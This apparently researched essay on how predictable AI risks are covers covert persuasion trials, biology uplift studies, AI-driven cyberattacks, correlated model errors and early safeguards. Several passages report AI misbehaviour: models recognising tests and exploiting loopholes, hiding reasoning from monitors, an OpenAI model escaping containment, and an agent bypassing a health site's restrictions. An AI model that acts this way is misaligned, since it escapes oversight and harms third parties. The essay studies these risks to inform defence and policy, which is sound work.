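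In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views while they used it for their own purposes. For four weeks, 3,160 registered American voters used a specially built assistant normally. For the next eight, some had a version that quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others kept the normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

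The eight covert weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0 to 0.069), a unit that compares the shift with how widely opinions vary. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). In an imaginary vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert version would produce a swing of 1 percentage point and the open one a swing of 21.

A short calculation shows where the other nine-tenths of the effect went.

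**average effect = share of people reached × effect on each person reached**

Using the covert assistant made people 51 percentage points more likely to hear it argue its side at least once, and Velez and colleagues estimate the effect on those who heard it at 0.068. Multiplying the two gives about 0.035, which matches the observed result apart from rounding. Limited reach therefore roughly halved the effect. The larger gap is the factor of about five between 0.068 and the 0.36 that one open conversation achieved.

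The covert version was weaker partly because the assistant made passing remarks instead of debating. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, against 212 in the open one. People whose normal habits gave the assistant more than twice as many persuasive conversations were no more persuaded. Persuasion also faded when Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). Multiplying a one-conversation result by the number of weeks would ignore both this fading and the lack of gain from extra conversations.

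A determined company might shift opinions more than this experiment did, because Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the instruction restrained and didn't train the model to be more persuasive. But they also chose a topic on which opinions should be easy to move, and added features that created more openings to discuss it. Users would also notice a harder push more easily. Even the restrained version struck them as more biased, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Still, a swing of one point could decide a close election, and an experiment on ordinary voters can't show what would happen if someone used AI to deceive a single head of government.

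### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Tests of biological knowledge leave out most of what an attacker would have to do. Among studies that compare people with and without AI, those done on paper or a screen have very different results from those done at a laboratory bench.

In an early study, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, asked 45 people to plan a biological attack on paper. Plans by those who had AI as well as the internet did not score significantly higher than the others, according to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). Models then improved, and in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts working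 without AI on three of the four tests that both groups took. The study was only partly randomised, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the advantage survives in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, one with AI and one with only the internet, and gave both eight weeks to complete harmless laboratory tasks without a teacher. The developers' extra filters on dangerous biology were switched off, so refusals should have been less of an obstacle than in ordinary use. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet.

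| Study | People | Age of the models | Work | Result with AI compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* | 45 | 2023 | Written plans | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Mid-2025 | Questions and computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Mid-2025 | Real laboratory | 5.2% succeeded against 6.6%, a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |

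The two later studies used models of about the same age, including some of the same ones, so better or worse AI can't explain the contrast. The participants differed, but most of the gap probably comes from the difference between answering a question and doing the laboratory work. People in both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to watch someone do the procedures.

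The trial does not show that AI is no help in a laboratory, because only nine people succeeded, four with AI and five without. If AI made no difference, that split would come up about 25% of the time. If AI doubled the success rate, the chance would be about 10%, and if it tripled the rate, about 4%. Someone who had thought "no difference" and "double" equally likely before the trial should now favour "no difference" by about 70 to 30, which is a real shift but not enough to rule out a doubling.

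The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and in most cases got further before failing. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The result surprised experts. Parry and colleagues had asked their panel to predict it, and the median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, at 30% and 40%. Perhaps people who have worked in laboratories for years forget how hard the skills were to learn. Of the 65 panelists who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, nine raised it and 30 did not change it.

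All of this concerns models from mid-2025, which are far behind current ones. More recent evidence comes from written tests such as *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which checks whether models can correctly adapt laboratory instructions. In August, the best of nine models scored 59.2% and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%, which suggests that strong models still make many mistakes, at least on paper. No newer randomised trial in a real laboratory appears to have been published. The panel expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Those figures could be too low, since forecasters have badly underestimated AI.

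One reason for the shortage is that developers release new models faster than trials can be completed. Four people worked on this trial for over a year at a cost of $1.9 million, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running, according to METR (2026). In METR's post, one of the trial's researchers proposes running a new trial about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests are still informative. In the meantime, companies would release models and tighten the safeguards later if a trial's results were worrying. The researcher accepts that this works only for releases that a company can take back, which excludes open-weight models.

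### Why tests can miss a danger

The evaluation gap is the difference between a model's performance in tests before release and its performance in real use. In the laboratory trial the gap was reassuring, because written tests had overstated how much AI helped novices. Tests can just as easily understate how useful a model will be.

People may learn to get more out of a model than the testers did. Two-fifths of the trial's AI group never showed the model a picture of their work, and in the study by Zhang and colleagues the models often did better alone than the novices using them. Other companies also build tools that make a model more capable after its release, and tests done at release can't include them.

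Rare failures are a separate, purely statistical problem. If a model completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, the usual 95% standard still allows a failure rate of up to about one in 1,000. At ten million uses a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures daily. Testers can run more trials, but real users will always use the model more often, and in stranger circumstances.

A model may also behave well because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Test questions often have a recognisable style, with invented company names and unusually tidy problems, and a model that has learned to act differently during tests will do so whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. Testers then can't infer much from a good result about how the model will act elsewhere.

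In the earlier invented example of an if-then commitment, waiting for test results made sense only if the tests caught a real danger slightly more than half the time. Suppose a test catches 90% of the dangerous models that don't recognise it and none of those that do. If 30% of dangerous models recognise the test, it catches 63% of them, so waiting makes sense. If half recognise it, it catches only 45%, and the company should stop waiting for the result.

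Developers have had a partial remedy in the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer, which a person or another program can check for signs of trouble. But the steps are useful only if they contain the thinking that leads to the action. A model might do some of that thinking without writing it down, or write an explanation that leaves out the real reason. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

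Better tests would help with some of this, though not with misuses that nobody has thought of.

### Forecasts that leave out the rest of the world

Lazar thinks many failed predictions about technology share a mistake called technological determinism. The forecaster infers the social outcome directly from what a machine can do, ignoring laws, habits and rival interests. Early critics of the internet reasoned that software would trap people in bubbles of agreeable opinion because it could. Others believed advertisers' claims that they could steer individuals, although research has found modest effects at most. The persuasion experiments fit this pattern, since the same technology had ten times the effect when researchers arranged the conversation as when people chose their own.

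Lazar thinks much of the theory of existential risk is deterministic too. Some of its supporters hold that a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter what kind of world it was released into. They could reply that the system's power would make those conditions irrelevant, just as a city's politics would make no difference to what a large asteroid did to it. But this reply assumes that the system would be that powerful, which the critics doubt.

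Lazar argues that people should still look ahead, but by making conditional projections instead of prophecies. A researcher would take a plausible extension of current AI, assume that today's institutions remain roughly as they are, and ask which features of the system would make particular harms or benefits more likely. For example, a few large companies control the platforms on which people shop, work and talk. If AI agents that act for users spread through those platforms, they are likely to concentrate power further. Such a projection doesn't predict that this will happen, but it identifies the hazard early enough for designers and legislators to act.

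Lazar's example of success is discrimination by automated decision systems. The harm has been less severe than the early research might have led people to fear, and he credits the researchers, who exposed the bias, worked out remedies and campaigned against the worst systems. This is plausible but hard to prove because, as with GPT-2, a warning can look wrong afterwards if it changes what people do.

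Lazar thinks looking ahead is most worthwhile when technology is advancing fast, research quickly reaches the public, the range of possible outcomes is wide and people can influence those outcomes to some degree. Kapoor and Narayanan would dispute that research reaches the public quickly, since they expect adoption to take decades. Lazar grants that parts of the economy will adopt AI slowly, but points out that a software update can give billions of people access to a new model overnight. Both views can be right, because a hospital can receive a new model much faster than it can reorganise its work around it.

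The method works only within what Lazar calls the technological horizon, meaning the possible futures that people can reasonably understand from current technology and institutions. It is debatable whether an AI that transformed every part of society falls within this horizon. Lazar suspects that it does, because such an AI would probably resemble today's systems, come from the same companies and arrive in a recognisable world. This reasoning is weakest if AI begins to improve itself quickly, because the technology and the world around it could then soon stop resembling the present. The method also produces no probabilities, so a government can't use it to judge whether a danger has a 2% or a 20% chance of being real, though it can help the government decide what to have ready.

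### Which predictions to trust

Some dangers are much easier to measure than others, and a single verdict on whether AI risk is predictable would hide this.

| Danger | What people can measure | What they can't yet measure | How predictions have erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass manipulation | The effect of a conversation, and how often such conversations happen | Effects over years | Too high for the 2024 elections |
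| Biological misuse | Knowledge, and novices' success in a laboratory | How much the newest models would help a real attacker | Too low on written tests, too high in the laboratory |
| Cyberattack | Success against practice networks | How many people will attack, and how much damage will spread | Too low on hacking ability, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit of their own |
| Loss of control | Behaviour in tests | Behaviour when a model doesn't suspect a test | No catastrophe to compare with |
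| Gradual loss of influence | Employment, and labour's share of income | The point at which societies stop recovering | Too early to say |

Tests of hacking have an advantage over tests of biology, because an attack on a practice network uses the same methods as a real one. Predictions about loss of control are the hardest to judge, because they have no track record of either success or failure.

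People who want safeguards before proof of harm naturally worry about missing a danger, but they should also worry about assuming that a capability will cause harm as soon as it exists. That assumption was wrong about the elections and, so far, about novices in laboratories. A small, temporary precaution does little harm if the assumption behind it is wrong, as with OpenAI's in 2019, but a long halt to AI development would do far more.

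For companies that rely on capability thresholds, passing a dangerous model is a worse error than a false alarm, because they then take no action, whereas a false alarm usually leads them only to add a safeguard too soon. This is a reason to treat a clean result as weak evidence whenever a model may have recognised the test.

Supporters of resilience can cite the laboratory trial and the persuasion experiment, which both suggest that real-world conditions slow AI down. But their approach is risky because capabilities can arrive earlier than forecast. The virology result came more than five years before most of the experts expected it, and a government that relied on their forecast to decide when to build a DNA screening system could have built it years too late.

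Researchers who fear a gradual decline don't need to predict a particular day, but they do need to track the right measures. Rising wages could be falsely reassuring, because in the model by Kulveit and colleagues, pay rises before it collapses. A fall in call-centre jobs could cause needless alarm if those workers later found better work.

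## Would harm come slowly enough to correct?

Poor forecasts matter less if people can see a harm growing and stop it before it gets too large. In the earlier example with invented numbers, waiting was better than acting early only if the chance of a usable warning was above about 0.38. A warning is usable only if a smaller harm comes before the large one, somebody notices it, and people respond in time. Even if each of these steps is likely, the chance of all three may be too low to justify waiting. If each has a 70% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, so acting early is better. At 80% each, the chance is about 0.51, and waiting is better.

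### From a forecast to a wave of attacks

Cyberattacks are the best test so far, because AI hacking went from a forecast to widespread harm in under three years. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a probability of at least 95%. In May 2025, the NCSC added that AI tools would very probably enable a wider range of attackers to break into computer systems by 2027.

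In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in which its models had done 80–90% of the work. The company had spotted the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days tracing it, closing accounts and alerting victims. Anthropic believes the hackers worked for the Chinese state. They targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, an article by the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how the AI followed a script but mapped the targets' systems, exploited flaws, moved from machine to machine and analysed what it found. The AI also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

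In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software flaws, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. Anthropic said the model could also turn newly discovered flaws into working attacks. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, warned against treating the model as a one-off. OpenAI had already introduced a specialised hacking model, and the Chinese company 360 had reported progress with its own system for finding flaws, so the ability was likely to spread.

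Officials then told organisations to hurry. By May the NCSC's chief technology officer was asking them to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software repairs as AI uncovered old flaws, The Record reported. By 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. It said, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

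ARTEX, an open-source AI tool meant for testing an organisation's own defences, was released in July. Attackers were misusing it by August, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026). The NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

The clearest numbers come from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data in the first half of October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is roughly 52 reports a day in October, ten in September and three or four the year before. The figures include breaches with any cause, and a company may report a breach weeks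 after it happens. But Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, and *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) describes a similar surge in South Korea.

In the United States, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November and a broader warning on 5 December. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI didn't name the victims or culprits. The federal cyber security agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Neither agency gave a count, so nobody can compare the American rise with Japan's.

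| Warning | Time until the rise of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| NCSC forecast, January 2024 | More than two and a half years |
| Anthropic's disclosure, November 2025 | Ten months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Five months |
| Five Eyes statement, June 2026 | Less than three months |
| Release of ARTEX, July 2026 | Two months or less |

How long defenders had depends on which warning they should have acted on. A forecast gives the most time but the least detail, and few hospital managers would spend money because of one. The November 2025 disclosure described a real attack with victims and gave defenders ten months, which is enough time to fix many systems. Defenders learned which tool to look for only after attackers had started using it.

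### What defenders did with the time

The organisations with early access to the new models repaired their software, and governments published advice. The UK AI Security Institute worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which explains how defenders can use AI to strengthen systems, detect intruders and automate their response.

Many others did little. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with old weaknesses that AI can now find. Woollacott's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (2026) reports that operators of critical infrastructure need to invest much more. In Japan, experts quoted in News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* said slow decisions inside organisations were letting the damage spread. The ruling party spoke of "a state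 of emergency in cyber space" by 12 October, according to Stanciuc's *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (2026). On 30 October the government was still promising to compile emergency measures quickly.

Taking a tool down achieves little once people have copies. ARTEX disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on 8 October. A count up to 24 November found 8,427 of its control panels exposed on the internet, and 7,596 of them (90%) had first appeared after the removal. ThreatRoundup points out that some of the panels belonged to researchers and professional testers.

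The NCSC nevertheless believes that good security practice would stop nearly all the attacks it has seen. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), it argues that the attackers exploited known weaknesses, and that their tools were faster, cheaper and more persistent but could do nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. Once an organisation has fixed a flaw, repeated attempts to exploit it will fail.

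A small calculation with invented numbers shows why speed still matters. Suppose attackers try to exploit a known flaw at random times, and every attempt succeeds until the organisation fixes the flaw.

**chance of a break-in before the repair = 1 − e^(−repair time ÷ average time between attempts)**

If attempts come every 300 days on average and a repair takes 30 days, the chance of an attempt during the repair is about 10%. If AI makes attempts ten times as frequent, the chance rises to about 63%. Cutting the repair time to three days brings it back to 10%. Repairs still work as a precaution, but slow ones become much riskier. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) quotes the FBI making a similar point, that ARTEX "significantly reduces the time required to chain attack techniques".

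The NCSC's judgement applies only to the attacks of autumn 2026, when criminals were mostly using cheap models. Defenders can't repair a flaw that only the attacker knows about, and models like Claude Mythos Preview are good at finding such flaws. In December the agency said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that frontier models had changed the risk for every organisation. For unknown flaws, NCSC New Zealand tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in, connect fewer systems to the internet, watch for unusual behaviour and plan their recovery. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants organisations to isolate affected systems automatically and have a person approve payments.

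People who trust society to correct harms as they appear can fairly point out that there were warnings, and that the known damage so far is mostly stolen data, interrupted services and lost money. Nobody has used AI to black out a country. But the response was only partial, even though the warnings were public, repeated and specific, which suggests that noticing a danger is easier than acting on it. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, which would be the next test of whether correction works.

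### A near miss at OpenAI

Victims of criminal cyberattacks can report them, but a failure inside an AI company may have no outside witnesses, so the company has to notice it. In September 2026, OpenAI noticed such a failure but had trouble stopping it.

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, the company paused some training for two weeks and set stricter rules, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Monitors were expected to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff were expected to stop the work if they could not rule out a serious breach in another 30 minutes. On 16 September, the company disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

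Four days later, a research model gained limited internet access from an environment that should have prevented it. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. Under the August rules, staff should have stopped it about two hours sooner.

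OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It described the changes it made in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and teams of models try to break out of the test environments to find gaps. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts staff and pauses the work automatically. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the control system fails, the most capable research models should now stop too, whereas in September a broken off switch left the model running. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not claim its environments were impossible to breach.

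The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the response. A person or program first has to detect the problem and decide that it is real, which took about 18 minutes in September. That is quick for a person, but a capable agent can do a great deal in that time, so the automatic pause may be the more useful change.

Kapoor and Narayanan could use the episode to support their view that dangerous behaviour becomes apparent while it is still fairly harmless. A model misbehaved in a minor way, people caught it and the company improved its controls. OpenAI had drawn this lesson from another failure in July. It wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use had exposed problems its tests had missed, and that fixing them had reinforced the value of releasing models step by step.

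Supporters of early safeguards can answer that the alert worked only because OpenAI had installed monitors before it needed them. Nobody had tested the safeguard that failed well enough in advance. The July incident had also been a warning, and the August rules were the response to it, yet a model got out again a month later. OpenAI moved towards this view during the September pause. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run of this kind.

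Each side relies on a different part of the same event. The monitors detected the problem but the stopping mechanism failed, and the model was not capable or persistent enough to do much harm during the delay. The episode is good evidence that current models show warning signs. It is much weaker evidence about a model that could hide what it was doing, because the monitors would then have nothing to report.

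Warnings also have to reach the people at risk. In June, one of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site, but the company didn't tell the authorities until September, according to TechSpot. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw individual patients' records. In November, California turned to a lawsuit, a slow form of correction, suing OpenAI over what the state says were at least 80 escapes from testing environments and asking a court to order safeguards.

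### How fast AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to give people time to fix problems. But the speed of adoption depends on who is adopting, and consumers have been very quick. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by July 2026 the UN panel estimated that more than a billion people used conversational AI every week.

Organisations have been slower to adopt AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used some kind of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. If the share kept growing by 6.5 percentage points a year, it would not reach half until about 2030. A November 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey found much higher use, with 88% of respondents saying their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. A company can easily meet that standard if its marketing team drafts emails with a chatbot.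 Only about a third of respondents' organisations had begun to expand AI across the whole organisation.

These figures support the slow-adoption argument about large-scale job losses but not about hacking, because attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks. AI companies are also among the fastest to adopt their own models, and the September accident happened before any outside adoption.

For misuse, a more relevant delay is the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average, measured by an index that combines many tests. A year earlier, it had estimated a lag of about 12 months. Open-weight models sometimes do worse in real use than their test scores suggest, so the practical lag could be longer.

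If open models lag the leading ones by three months to a year, models with the hacking ability of April 2026 would become freely available between July 2026 and April 2027. The autumn attacks do not prove that they already have. According to Martin, the NCSC blamed hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (sellers of unauthorised access to closed models), and said the tools gave attackers no new ability. Weaker models were enough to cause the rise in attacks, and a second rise could follow when open models match the leading models of last spring.

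OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. OpenAI has an interest in making this claim because it sells AI to defenders, but the arithmetic supports it. A hospital that needs a year to approve a new security tool would use up the whole window, even on the longest estimate of the lag.

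### When everything fails together

Some failures would leave no time for correction because they would hit everyone at once. Suppose 100 services each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is one a day, whether the services fail independently or all depend on one AI model that fails 1% of the time. But independent failures would be spread over many days, while a failure of the shared model would take down all 100 services on the same day.

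| On a given day | 100 independent services | 100 services that depend on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nothing fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that five or more fail | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10^200 | 1% |

With independent services, something breaks on most days, so people get plenty of practice at repairs. They learn which backups work, and a hospital whose system is down can send patients to one that is still running. With one shared model, all the services run without a failure for about three months on average and then fail together. An official who judged safety by the number of days without a failure would prefer the shared model. But shared dependence removes the small failures that might have served as a warning.

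As with the two telecommunications networks described earlier, a second model helps only if it fails at different times from the first. Even partial dependence can do damage. If half of the 100 services switched to a second model, and it failed on half the occasions when the first did, the chance of losing all 100 would still be 0.5%.

Different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked among the wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company were more alike, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different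 companies. "Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" (2025), by Goel and colleagues, found the same trend and pointed out that if a company uses one model to check another's work, the checker may miss the errors that the first model makes.

These studies mostly measured wrong answers to test questions, not how often services go down together. Two models can share a misconception about medicine and still run in separate data centres, so one power cut would not stop both. The findings are most relevant to bad judgement, such as a hundred banks misjudging the same kind of loan.

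Financial regulators worry about many firms depending on the same AI models. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to underestimate the same risk, and compared this to the collective mispricing of debt before the 2008 crisis. It also warned that trading systems built on similar models might all sell at once in a crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which had found that a few companies supply most of the technology, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked good data. Officials therefore often can't yet see when a shared dependence is dangerous. According to RUSI, concern spread to possible attacks on the banking system after the release of Claude Mythos Preview.

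On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. AI was not involved, but the failure shows how harm can spread before anyone can correct it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some airlines took days to recover. The update was for a product that companies had bought to make themselves safer, and it spread so widely because they installed such updates automatically. The NCSC's advice to repair flaws faster is sound, but if everybody installs the same repair within the hour, a faulty one does its damage before anyone can give warning. Releasing updates to a small group first reduces that risk but leaves everyone else exposed to the original flaw a little longer.

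### Which dangers would give warning

The amount of warning people get doesn't determine whether they can reverse the damage. People recovered from the CrowdStrike failure, which came with almost no warning. Scientists have warned about climate change for decades, but much of its damage is permanent.

| Danger | Would smaller harms come first? | Could people reverse the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Common cyberattacks | Yes, many | Mostly, but stolen data stays stolen |
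| A long attack on a power grid | Probably, as smaller intrusions | Slowly, and not the deaths |
| Failure of a widely shared model | Perhaps not | Usually, if people can still work without it |
| An AI-assisted epidemic | Perhaps not | No, though vaccines and quarantine could limit it |
| Publishing a dangerous model's weights | Perhaps, through tests or earlier models | No, nobody can recall the copies |
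| Gradual loss of human influence | Yes, but the signs are ambiguous | At first, and perhaps not later |
| A permanent seizure of power | Perhaps, as the group gains control | No, if it really is permanent |
| Loss of control over AI | So far, yes | By definition there is no clear way back |

Correcting harm after it occurs has worked best for common cyberattacks. They happen often, victims usually find out, and defenders learn something from each one that they can use against the next. Some of the harm is still permanent, because a stolen medical history can't be replaced the way a bank replaces a stolen card number.

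An epidemic would leave much less time for correction. A group trying to make a biological weapon would work in secret, and outsiders might never learn of its failures. The first public sign could be a cluster of sick people, when the pathogen would already be spreading. Better disease surveillance could detect the outbreak earlier, but only after the attack had begun.

A gradual loss of influence would instead produce years of signals, but people could explain each one in some other way.

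Loss of control is the hardest case to judge. Since July 2026 the public has had many small incidents to learn from, which is more warning than many people expected. But as models become harder to monitor, a fall in reported incidents could mean either that developers have solved the problem or that they can no longer detect it.

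## Do early measures work, and what do they cost?

The worked examples so far assumed a safeguard that costs 10 and removes 80% of the harm. Nobody has such figures for real AI safeguards. Most of these safeguards are less than two years old, and the catastrophes they guard against have not happened, so the evidence usually concerns something narrower, such as how many dangerous requests a filter blocks.

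### What experts expect to work

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 specialists to rate 27 measures that developers of large models could take, and 76 finished the survey. They rated each measure against four kinds of harm: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and weapons or other serious threats to public health.

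| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work (lowest and highest of the four harms) |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Outside checks on how a company runs its tests | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Red lines, set by a third party, that trigger a halt | 51–78% |

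These figures record opinions. Even if 91% of experts think incident reporting would reduce a risk, the reduction might be small. Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator was watching. They left out costs, so an expert could call a measure effective and still oppose it. Only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules.

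Most of the favoured measures produce information. An incident report can't stop an attack by itself, so its value depends on whether an official reads it and a company then changes something. One expert worried that officials would receive more reports than they could use.

### Filters against biological misuse

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent in July.

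Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, separate programs that read a conversation and block dangerous material. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 machine-written prompts meant to get round a model's training, and the classifiers cut the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%. In ordinary use, they added 23.7% to the computation and refused an extra 0.38% of requests. At a million requests a day, they would refuse an extra 3,800, presumably mostly harmless questions from people who work in biology or chemistry.

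A 4.4% success rate is low for one attempt, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, 16 different ones would give about an even chance of at least one success. In practice, a company can close an account after the first few attempts, and someone building a weapon needs many good answers. The filter therefore depends on the monitoring around it, and it does nothing about open-weight models.

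Nobody knows whether these filters have prevented an attack. There may have been little to prevent in 2025, since the laboratory trial with that year's models found no clear advantage for novices who used AI. But by starting early, developers learned to make the filters more efficient, and in January 2026 Anthropic reported a new version that added only about 1% to the computation. A company that had waited for proof of danger would have had to start with a less efficient version.

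### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

The restricted release of April 2026 was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic gave access to a group of large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use.

Nobody has published a count of how many flaws the organisations repaired before anyone else found them. A repair also protects only the people who install it. The attacks of autumn 2026 are a poor test of the policy, because most used weaker models to exploit known flaws. A better test will come when open-weight models can find unknown flaws as well as this model did.

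The organisations outside the first group bore much of the burden, since they had to wait for others to find and fix flaws in software they used. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, an essay on British policy, oliritchie objects that the company's owners chose who got access and elected representatives had no say. According to the essay, the Chancellor had told banks to prepare for a major security event. A government might have chosen much the same organisations, but it would have had to justify its choice to the hospitals it left out.

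### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They returned on 1 July, 19 days later. According to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), Mythos came back in a limited form with added safeguards.

The choice of export controls suggests that officials were worried about foreign users, and the added safeguards suggest a worry about misuse, but outsiders can't check either guess very well. An executive order that month had set up a voluntary arrangement that lets the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the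 result is a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement.

The withdrawal therefore harmed people in known ways, while its benefit is unknown. Customers who had built products on the two models had to switch or wait, and Anthropic lost sales. Defenders lost access to the models along with everyone else. The episode did show that a government can quickly remove a model that runs on its developer's servers and later let it return. It could not do this with a model whose weights had been published. But a company can't prepare for a test whose standard is secret. By Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria, an order like this also needs a much stronger justification than a reporting law, because it bypasses normal lawmaking.

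### Evaluators inside the companies

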